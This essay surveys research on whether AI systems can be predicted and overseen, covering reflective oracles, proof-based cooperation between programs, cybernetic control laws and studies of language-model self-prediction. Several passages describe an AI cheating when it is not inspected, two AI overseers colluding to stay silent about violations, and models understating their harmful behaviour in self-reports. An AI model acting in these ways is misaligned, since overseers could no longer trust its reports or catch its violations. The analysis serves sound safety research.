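Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They proved that in a known repeated game, players with these beliefs eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads or tails at random with about equal probability.

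Players may not know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players may never learn these things, because they may believe that experimenting is too dangerous. Players can instead use Thompson sampling, where they pick one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. The probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response then approaches 1 over time.

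None of this contradicts the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's diversity condition requires a chance-free version of every strategy, and this class lacks some of them. For example, one strategy in the class uses the oracle each day to predict the next program on a list of all programs, then does the opposite. Every chance-free strategy in the class is on that list, so on at least one day it makes a move that the opposing strategy never makes that day, and it therefore can't be the chance-free version of that strategy. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, but the construction excludes most of these because it covers only games that a program can describe. In those games, the oracle can make two moves exactly equal in value.

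### What "limit-computable" costs

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that for each quantity, a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the true value. However, nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

The halting problem is limit-computable in the same sense. One can guess that a program will run forever, start running it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but nobody knows whether it is right while the program is still running. Similarly, a player who approximated a reflective oracle couldn't tell at any given moment whether a forecast of 50% was nearly exact or completely wrong. The theorems therefore show that equals can have mutually consistent beliefs, but they don't provide a method for making reliable forecasts by a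 deadline.

All the players must also use the same oracle, because different oracles can break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for independent players, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a shared culture or parts of a single mind. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions infra-Bayesianism as another possible approach. Its agents have only partial models of the world, so they don't need a complete theory of their opponents.

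### An agent that predicts itself

The shared oracle is easier to justify when an agent predicts itself. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, which is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI chooses each action by searching through all its possible future plans. Self-AIXI instead forecasts its own future behaviour, as a chess player might ask, "If I move my knight here and then play the way I usually do, how will the game go?" In simplified form, after history h it chooses

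the action a with the highest V(h, a),

where V is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. The agent doesn't know its own strategy and learns about it by observing what it does.

For this to work, the agent's actual strategy must be among those it considers possible. The 2023 proposal assumed this without identifying a class of strategies for which it holds. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle are such a class. They did not prove that the agent eventually acts as well as AIXI. The earlier argument for that relies on a further technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any particular class.

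### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Each player in matching pennies wants the other's prediction to fail, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma may want the other to predict it correctly. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

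*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses proofs instead. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, it may seem that each will wait for the other, but Löb's theorem, which blocks an agent from approving its own copy, here produces cooperation. Let A mean that Alice's FairBot cooperates and B that Bob's does, with □ again standing for provability:

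1. By the programs' definitions, □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. The formal system can prove step 2 by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore also proves "A and B".
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't have to share any code. FairBot is also safe against a program that always defects, because a sound logical system cannot prove that such an opponent will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is a "program equilibrium", in which neither player gains by submitting a different program. The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, but the 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length.

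A small change in the design reverses the result. Suppose a program cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. It will defect against its own copy, even though it seems friendlier than FairBot. A proof that both copies defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Programs that can predict each other therefore don't necessarily cooperate.

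### One AI overseeing its equal

An overseer with time to inspect only part of an AI's work may be playing a version of matching pennies. The overseer wants to inspect when the AI cheats, and an AI that wants to cheat will try to do so when nobody is inspecting. If the two are equals, neither can count on predicting the other's next move.

The overseer can manage without such predictions. Suppose that cheating is worth 1 to the AI if it goes undetected and costs it 9 if the overseer catches it. If the overseer inspects a random share q of the work, the AI's expected gain from cheating is

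(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q,

which is negative if q is above 10%. The AI may know q exactly, as long as it can't foresee which items the overseer will pick. The overseer doesn't know the AI's preferences exactly either, but it can allow for this by inspecting more than seems necessary. This works only if an inspection reliably reveals cheating and the AI cares about the penalty. If a single undetected act could be catastrophic, random checks are not enough.

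Probabilities are also useful to the overseer because it may be able to estimate how often an AI cheats on a certain kind of task even when it can't predict the next instance. If the AI reacts to those estimates, they can go out of date, so the overseer has to keep checking them against new inspections.

Random inspection doesn't protect against violations if the overseer is an AI that would rather cooperate with the system it oversees than report it. Suppose two AIs check each other's work, and each would prefer both to stay silent about violations than both to report them. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, with silence as cooperation. As FairBot illustrates, two programs could both stay silent without exchanging messages if each can read the other's code. Today's AI models are neural networks and can't prove theorems about each other's behaviour as FairBot does. However, a model checking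 its own copy might predict it well enough by considering what it would do in the copy's place.

Developers can make this harder by using a different model as the overseer and not telling either system which model the other is. They can also change the incentives so that an AI does better by reporting a violation even when it expects the other to stay silent, and does better when both report than when both stay silent. Predicting the other correctly then gives it no reason to stay silent.

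## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Self-AIXI, the ideal agent that predicts its own choices, relies on an oracle that no ordinary program can replace. A language model has no oracle, so it has to predict its own behaviour with the same kind of computation it uses to act.

### What an exact self-forecast costs

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, examines how long it must take to forecast the decisions of "deciders", programs that answer yes or no by a deadline, with silence counting as no. Any method that correctly forecasts every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider itself, by the diagonal argument for limited time. A decider that simulates itself has to go through every step of its decision, plus the extra steps needed to run the simulation. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself",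 and that this is why people feel their choices are open until they have made them.

A general method that always predicts a program's decision before it is made must skip some of the program's steps, so it will sometimes be wrong. Some programs have steps that can be skipped without causing errors. For example, a program that computes its answer in one second and then waits an hour before printing it could print the answer almost an hour early.

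Lloyd's proof shows that every general method for predicting our decisions sometimes takes as much effort as we put into making them. Lloyd also writes that anyone predicting our decisions must put in that much effort "on average", but the proof doesn't show this, and Lloyd's own lunches are a counterexample. For years Lloyd studied the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe at length, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife always knew what the order would be, presumably from memory. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how accurate quick forecasts are on average.

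A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and performs a fixed amount of computation, called a forward pass, for each token. If its answer will be a single word, it might work out the word early in a pass and use the rest of the pass to work out something about it. A story takes hundreds of passes, each depending on the words already chosen, so the model can't simulate the whole story in one pass. It could write the story first and then describe it, but then it would no longer be predicting what it will write.

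### Comparing a model with an outsider

A correct self-report does not prove self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But another model could infer the temperature at least as accurately from the same prompt and text, so the correct report does not show that the first model had privileged access, which means knowing something about oneself that an observer with the same outside evidence does not. People have privileged access to their hunger, for example, because they can know they are hungry without watching themselves eat.

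Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test for privileged access that later studies have adopted. They asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The test compares two models:

1. Researchers record how model A responds to many prompts.
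2. They fine-tune A, meaning that they train it further, on 30,000 questions and answers about its own responses.
3. They fine-tune model B on the same number of questions and answers about A.
4. Both models predict A's responses to new kinds of prompt, without writing out any reasoning.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. Before they were trained to make these predictions, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

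In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. After training, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a property of its answer by simulating the answer internally and then computing the property.

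That would explain why the models failed on longer responses. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character of a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

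### Self-knowledge or similarity

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. One objection is that a model may predict itself well only because it resembles itself, in which case a very similar model would predict it equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, then asked the model which sentence was better English. They ran a similar test on choosing the next word.

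If a model has privileged access to itself, its stated judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. In the grammar test, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. These models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the gains Binder and colleagues got from such training. But it leaves open whether a near-twin of Llama would have predicted Llama as well as Llama did.

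In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a model's inner workings. In one task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model had to predict whether and how this would change the output. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time about itself, and Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right 54.1% of the time about Qwen. In another task, predicting how removing a hint would change a multiple-choice answer, the two models scored 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9% on itself in the two tasks.

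The remaining task was to describe which inputs activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 76.2 out of 100 when explaining itself. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 when explaining it, which is not a significant difference, and Qwen scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that models explained a target better when their activations resembled the target's. In this task at least, the advantage extended to other models in the same family. An overseer could therefore train a close relative to explain a model, although the relative might share its faults.

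Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about models' explanations of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. A different model from the same family might have explained the behaviour equally well.

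*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the input names suggested a range. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour or the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

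The length of the behaviour being predicted may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' hint task concerns a single letter, which a model might work out in one pass, while the behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied can extend over a whole response. Length can't be the full explanation, because Binder and colleagues also tested hints and found no self-advantage.

### Reports on internal states

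A model could also detect something about its present state without being able to predict its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this kind of detection by adding patterns to the activations of Claude models. One pattern was the difference between a model's activations for text in capitals and for ordinary text. When Lindsey injected it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. It detected the injection before its own output could have revealed it. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

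In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer seems to have depended on those earlier activations, and altering them was enough to make the answer false.

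Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such models may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections too, and could not reliably tell prompts from injections when offered both as answers. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude version that Lindsey used.

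In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them and asked which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. However, a simple classifier reading the model's activations reached 99.1%, so the answer was easy to find and the model could succeed without a general ability to inspect itself. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a later layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

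### Forecasts of conduct by frontier models

Overseers usually want to know what a model will do across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules. The sycophancy test, for instance, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The model had to predict these rates.

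The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

| Information supplied | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, another model reading the same record |
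| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

The models predicted their own behaviour better when they were given more information, but not when the question asked about "you". Knowing how they differed from other models could have helped, since as much as 97% of the reliable variation in some evaluations was specific to the model. Instead, they seem to have described how AI assistants usually behave.

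Frontier models' direct self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation was 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Reasoning first made frontier models somewhat better at predicting AI behaviour, but it helped them predict other models as much as themselves.

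### Why self-reports fail

A model may lack access to the fact it is asked about. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single answer forms within one forward pass, where training can teach the model to read it, but that no single pass represents a rate across hundreds of conversations. To find that rate by simulation, the model would have to run all those conversations. A model may also have the information but not use it. Early in OLMo's training, Rubin and colleagues' classifier could already locate the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance.

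A forecast may also be wrong because the actual situation differs from the one the model used to make it. In tasks with tools, Blandfort and Pawar showed the model only the opening state, though its later actions would depend on what the tools returned. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If its forecasts improve when it receives the exact questions, part of the earlier error came from a vague description.

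Finally, a model may misreport what it could have predicted. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, a test of misuse under pressure, their direct reports denied almost all misuse and had no correlation with their behaviour. When they instead had to choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to misuse, the correlation rose to 0.21. The new question supplied little extra information, so the models must have had more information than their direct reports showed, even if it was only general knowledge about AI. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Training a model to sound harmless could also produce these denials without any intent to deceive.

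None of these failures involves the diagonal argument, because the researchers asked for the forecast in one conversation and measured the behaviour in another. The model could not react to its own prediction. The argument would apply if a user told a model to predict its next answer and then give a different one.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, even if the model isn't deliberately contradicting the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A correct forecast would have to be a fixed point, meaning one that still holds after the model is trained on it. Repeatedly recording the new behaviour and retraining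 on it could approach such a point if each round changed the behaviour less than the last.

### Using self-forecasts in oversight

An overseer who can put a model in the situation and watch doesn't need to ask it what it would do. Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both acknowledge this about their own tasks. Asking becomes useful when a test would be too expensive or dangerous, or when the overseer wants to know why a model did something and no experiment can isolate the cause.

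The overseer can still score the model's forecasts in situations it can test, and compare them with forecasts made without consulting the model. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, the average measured behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53 with the target's behaviour, far better than any self-report. Direct self-reports added no detectable predictive power to that average, and self-predictions based on the exact questions added a little. For now, an overseer who cannot test a model would do better to look at how similar models behaved than to ask it.

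Even a good score would not show that a model's self-predictions can be trusted, because the model could forecast honestly wherever it expected a check and misreport elsewhere. A model's claim that it would never do something harmful deserves little weight, given that the models understated their harmful behaviour. An admission deserves more weight because it goes against that bias, and the overseer can test it.

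Binder and colleagues warn that better self-prediction could also help copies of a model coordinate. They tested whether their self-prediction training improved such coordination and found no clear gain, but the models they used date from 2024.

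## Whether a controller must model or match what it controls

A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, so control does not always require prediction. However, writers often cite two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, to argue that an overseer must be as complex as the AI it oversees. One is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The other is the good regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970.

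### Six disturbances and two responses

Ashby describes regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the outcome the same, or at least within an acceptable set. Unlike Wolpert's control devices, it doesn't have to report what it has brought about. Here is a table with six disturbances and two responses:

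| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |

Neither response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, so each outcome appears at most once in each column and at most twice in the table. Six disturbances therefore leave at least three outcomes, however the regulator chooses its responses. It can reach this minimum by choosing A for the odd-numbered disturbances and B for the others, which leaves a, c and e.

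With r disturbances and c responses, the same counting leaves at least r/c outcomes. Ashby measures variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In the example, the minimum is log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If column B contained six new letters, the value would be higher, because all six disturbances would lead to different outcomes whatever the regulator did.

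Ashby also proved a version for continuing disturbances, in which a regulator can remove no more variety than the amount of information it can transmit. Suppose a person approves or rejects one action a minute, while an AI takes a thousand a minute. If each action is equally likely to need approval or rejection, the person can't judge them all correctly.

### What the law counts

The proof assumes that a response never gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Ashby knew that this often fails. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing, and the tortoise doesn't need a different response to each. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, it can cover up to k × c disturbances, and the law becomes

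V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log k.

If response A gave outcome a for all six disturbances, k would be 6 and one response would be enough. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), Heylighen and Joslyn note that people often quote a stronger version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. They point out that this version omits the last term and is not true in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving randomly at a faster or slower speed.

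Under the law, therefore, only disturbances that would lead to different outcomes count, and only outcomes the regulator cares about. Suppose an AI with billions of parameters controls the fuel supply of a boiler, and its overseer cares only that the boiler doesn't burst. A relief valve that opens above a set pressure is enough, provided it can release steam as fast as the boiler can make it. The AI's internal states can affect the outcome only through the pressure, so the valve doesn't have to match them. Ashby warned against blaming a system's size for the difficulty of regulating it. He thought the usual cause was the variety of the disturbances, and that finding a constraint on them could make an apparently impossible task possible.

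Variety is also different from complexity, since a simple rule can produce an enormous variety of responses. Noise-cancelling headphones produce a different sound wave for each noise by playing the opposite of what the microphone picks up, and they need no model of the source of the noise.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The good regulator theorem seems to be about models rather than numbers of responses. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends only on S and R. The probability of each state is fixed. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

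H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, R = h(S). In outline, the proof is:

1. Suppose that in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂.
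2. It could shift some probability towards whichever of these outcomes is more common overall. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all.
3. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It loses nothing by always taking the same one.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They accept that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but call those unnecessarily complex.

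The theorem is much weaker than the slogan that every good regulator must be a model. The function h can map a million states to two actions, or every state to the same action, so a regulator that always does the same thing would count as a model of whatever it regulates. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for a regulator's complexity.

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen. He objects, among other things, that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that merely copies the state would count as a model even though it doesn't have to infer anything. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

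Low entropy is also a strange standard for success, because a consistently bad outcome meets it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which would be a "good" regulator because the temperature hardly varies. For an overseer, the equivalent would be an AI that does the same harmful thing every time.

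### A doorstop's beliefs about the door

A theorem can cover every regulator if it uses a broad enough definition of a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete, deterministic steps. An observer chooses which of their joint states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

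They prove that an agent is a good regulator in this sense exactly when an observer can interpret it as having certain beliefs about its environment. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that the agent "believes" possible. These beliefs must change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings, and they must always imply that the agent's goal is met.

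The interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the door is in a position from which it stays open. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They stress that the observer supplies the goal and the beliefs, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must start by building a model. An overseer could therefore be a good regulator of an AI with no more of a model of it than a doorstop has of a door.

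### Repairs that add memory and varied goals

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator needs an internal model. He let the regulator see only some data X, instead of assuming perfect information, and changed its goal from low entropy to high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends only on the probabilities of the system's possible states given X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version of this result for regulators that have imperfect knowledge and minimise entropy.

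This shows only that the regulator acts as if it had worked out those probabilities. To show that it must store them, Wentworth added a gap in time. The regulator sees X, keeps some information M, and later receives a second piece of data, Y, which determines the task. He proved that M must contain exactly the probabilities of the system's states given X, in some encoding, if:

- the regulator chooses optimally;
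- it has only M and Y when it makes its choice;
- it keeps as little information as it can without losing optimality;
- for any two different sets of probabilities, some task Y has different best actions.

For example, suppose a day guard leaves a note for a night guard who could be asked anything about the building. The note would have to include everything relevant that the day guard had learned. If the night guard only has to lock the front door at ten, the note can be blank. A controller needs a full model when it could face any task, and most overseers face a much narrower range.

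### Agents that cope with many changes or many goals

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind make the link between varied tasks and models more precise. The first concerns causal models, which specify which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, make these assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which does not change the environment variables that determine its reward. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, doesn't change which disease the patient has.
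- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent knows what has changed in the environment and still chooses optimally after any "local" change to any of the variables, including random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value.

They prove that for almost all such environments, the agent's decisions determine the full causal model of every variable that influences its reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit very weak causal links. When the agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best possible decision) is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

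*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the other theorem, which is about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current one and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. The agent always has at least two actions available and doesn't choose at random. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, including either-or combinations of such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

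If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P of every transition between states, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 50%, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points.

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes turns on a green light. We ask the agent to press it a hundred times and to commit beforehand to getting either at most 40 green lights or more than 40. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal. By repeating the question with cutoffs other than 40 and noting where the agent switches, we can estimate how often the light turns green.

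Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each of their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell at about the rate the theorem suggests as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to environments that the agent sees only in part.

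The result does not hold for agents whose goals must all be met by their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing definite about any single transition probability. For example, the choices may show that one door leads home more often than another, but not how often either does.

### Whether these theorems apply to a human overseer

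We can apply the theorems to oversight by treating the overseer as the agent and the AI as its environment. None of the theorems implies that a human overseer needs a full model of the AI.

The 2025 theorem would apply only if the overseer could steer the AI through almost any sequence of states on request. An overseer who only has to keep the AI out of a few dangerous states has far fewer goals. The 2024 theorem would apply only if the overseer made nearly optimal judgments after every local change to anything in the AI or its surroundings that affects the overseer's reward. Even then, the overseer's model would leave out whatever doesn't affect that reward, which in the boiler example could include most of the AI's knowledge.

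An overseer who rejects everything the AI produces needs no model, but loses the value of every good output. This is consistent with the theorem because such an overseer has high regret. To reject the bad outputs and accept nearly all the good ones in changing conditions, the overseer has to know more about what makes an output good or bad.

If we treat the AI as the agent instead, the theorems could help its overseer. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a capable AI's model of its environment and using it to check the AI's plans. The guarantee becomes stronger as the AI gets better at long tasks, which is when people most need such checks. However, the extracted model describes only the environment, so an overseer would have to infer the AI's goals from its behaviour. The model may also miss rare events, so an overseer worried about rare disasters could not rely on it. For a transition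 with a probability of 0.1%, the figures used above allow an error of almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability.

### The claim that people cannot match an AI's variety

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses both cybernetic results to argue about superintelligence. It also cites Ashby's observation that a regulator that responds only to errors can't be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero it would have no information to act on. This is a good reason to check an AI's actions before they take effect. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in an icy wind, whose skin senses the cold so that its body can produce more heat before its blood cools. But control often doesn't need to be perfect. An ordinary thermostat responds only to errors, and a room that is half a degree too cold is still comfortable.

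Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) take the strong reading in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for how companies should govern AI agents. They write that the law of requisite variety "shows unaided human oversight fails structurally". For oversight to be effective, they require the variety of human responses, multiplied by the effect of any tools that amplify it, to be at least as great as the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

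They are right that a person can't personally review thousands of actions a minute, and they propose tools to help. But their condition counts everything the agents might do, and Ashby's law counts only differences that reach an outcome someone cares about. A company can reduce these differences before any person has to respond:

- An AI that buys office supplies could choose among millions of products. If it pays with a prepaid card that holds €100, it can't spend more than €100, whichever products it chooses.
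- An AI that analyses a customer database could write any command at all. If it works on a separate copy, none of its commands can damage the original.
- Melo and colleagues' proposed AI must end in one of about 32 final states. Its overseers can prepare a response to each one, however many steps led there.

Telukunta and colleagues do mention this approach, drawing on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who combined amplifying a manager's variety with reducing the variety that reaches the manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that people can keep control without approving every action, through limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures. It adds that these measures are valuable only if they still work when conditions change. For instance, the prepaid card stops protecting the company if someone later gives the AI access to the main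 bank account.

Each restriction also covers only some outcomes. Working on a copy protects the original database, but the AI could still leak customers' addresses from the copy. If it is allowed to message employees, it might persuade one of them to change the original. The overseer has to decide which outcomes matter and then look for every way the AI could affect them, which may be hard if the AI is better than the overseer at finding them.

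### The cost in usefulness

Narrowing what an AI can do also prevents some useful actions. The buying agent can't order a €150 chair, even if the chair normally costs €300, and an AI with 32 final states can't write a report. A person can approve exceptions, but if the agent handles 1,000 purchases a day and 5% exceed the limit, reviewing those 50 at two minutes each takes 100 minutes a day. Raising the limit would save some of that time but also increase what the company could lose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the costs of effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using such agents, their ability to work on their own.

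Restricting an AI reduces its usefulness most when its useful and harmful actions look alike. An AI that manages a company needs to sign contracts, move money and persuade people, and it could do harm through any of these. Blocking them would make it useless for the job. Its overseer could still limit the size of each payment, but would also have to judge whether each contract or argument was sound. That requires knowing the business and what the AI is trying to achieve, though not everything the AI knows.

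## Foreseeing what a more capable system will do

An overseer who lets an AI sign contracts or move money needs some idea of what it will do with those powers. One well-known argument holds that nobody can have this foresight about an AI smarter than themselves. It goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors cannot write realistic characters much smarter than they are, because they would have to think of everything the character thinks of. Yampolskiy turned the idea into a proof by contradiction:

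1. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. In any situation, the person could work out what the superintelligence would do, and do the same.
3. The person would then make decisions as good as the superintelligence's.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

Unlike the diagonal argument, this argument applies even if the target does not react to the prediction, but it holds only if the predictor works unaided. A student who copies a chess engine's moves plays as well as the engine without being a strong player. Similarly, an overseer who ran a copy of an AI in a sandbox could predict some of its decisions without being as smart as the AI.

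The conclusion is also narrow, because it rules out only the ability to predict every decision. One bad move can lose a game of chess, so someone who could guess a champion's choice in 39 positions out of 40 might still lose to the champion regularly if the remaining position was the one that mattered. An overseer much weaker than a system could therefore still predict most of its decisions, though the exceptions may be the ones the overseer most needs to foresee.

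### Predicting who will win

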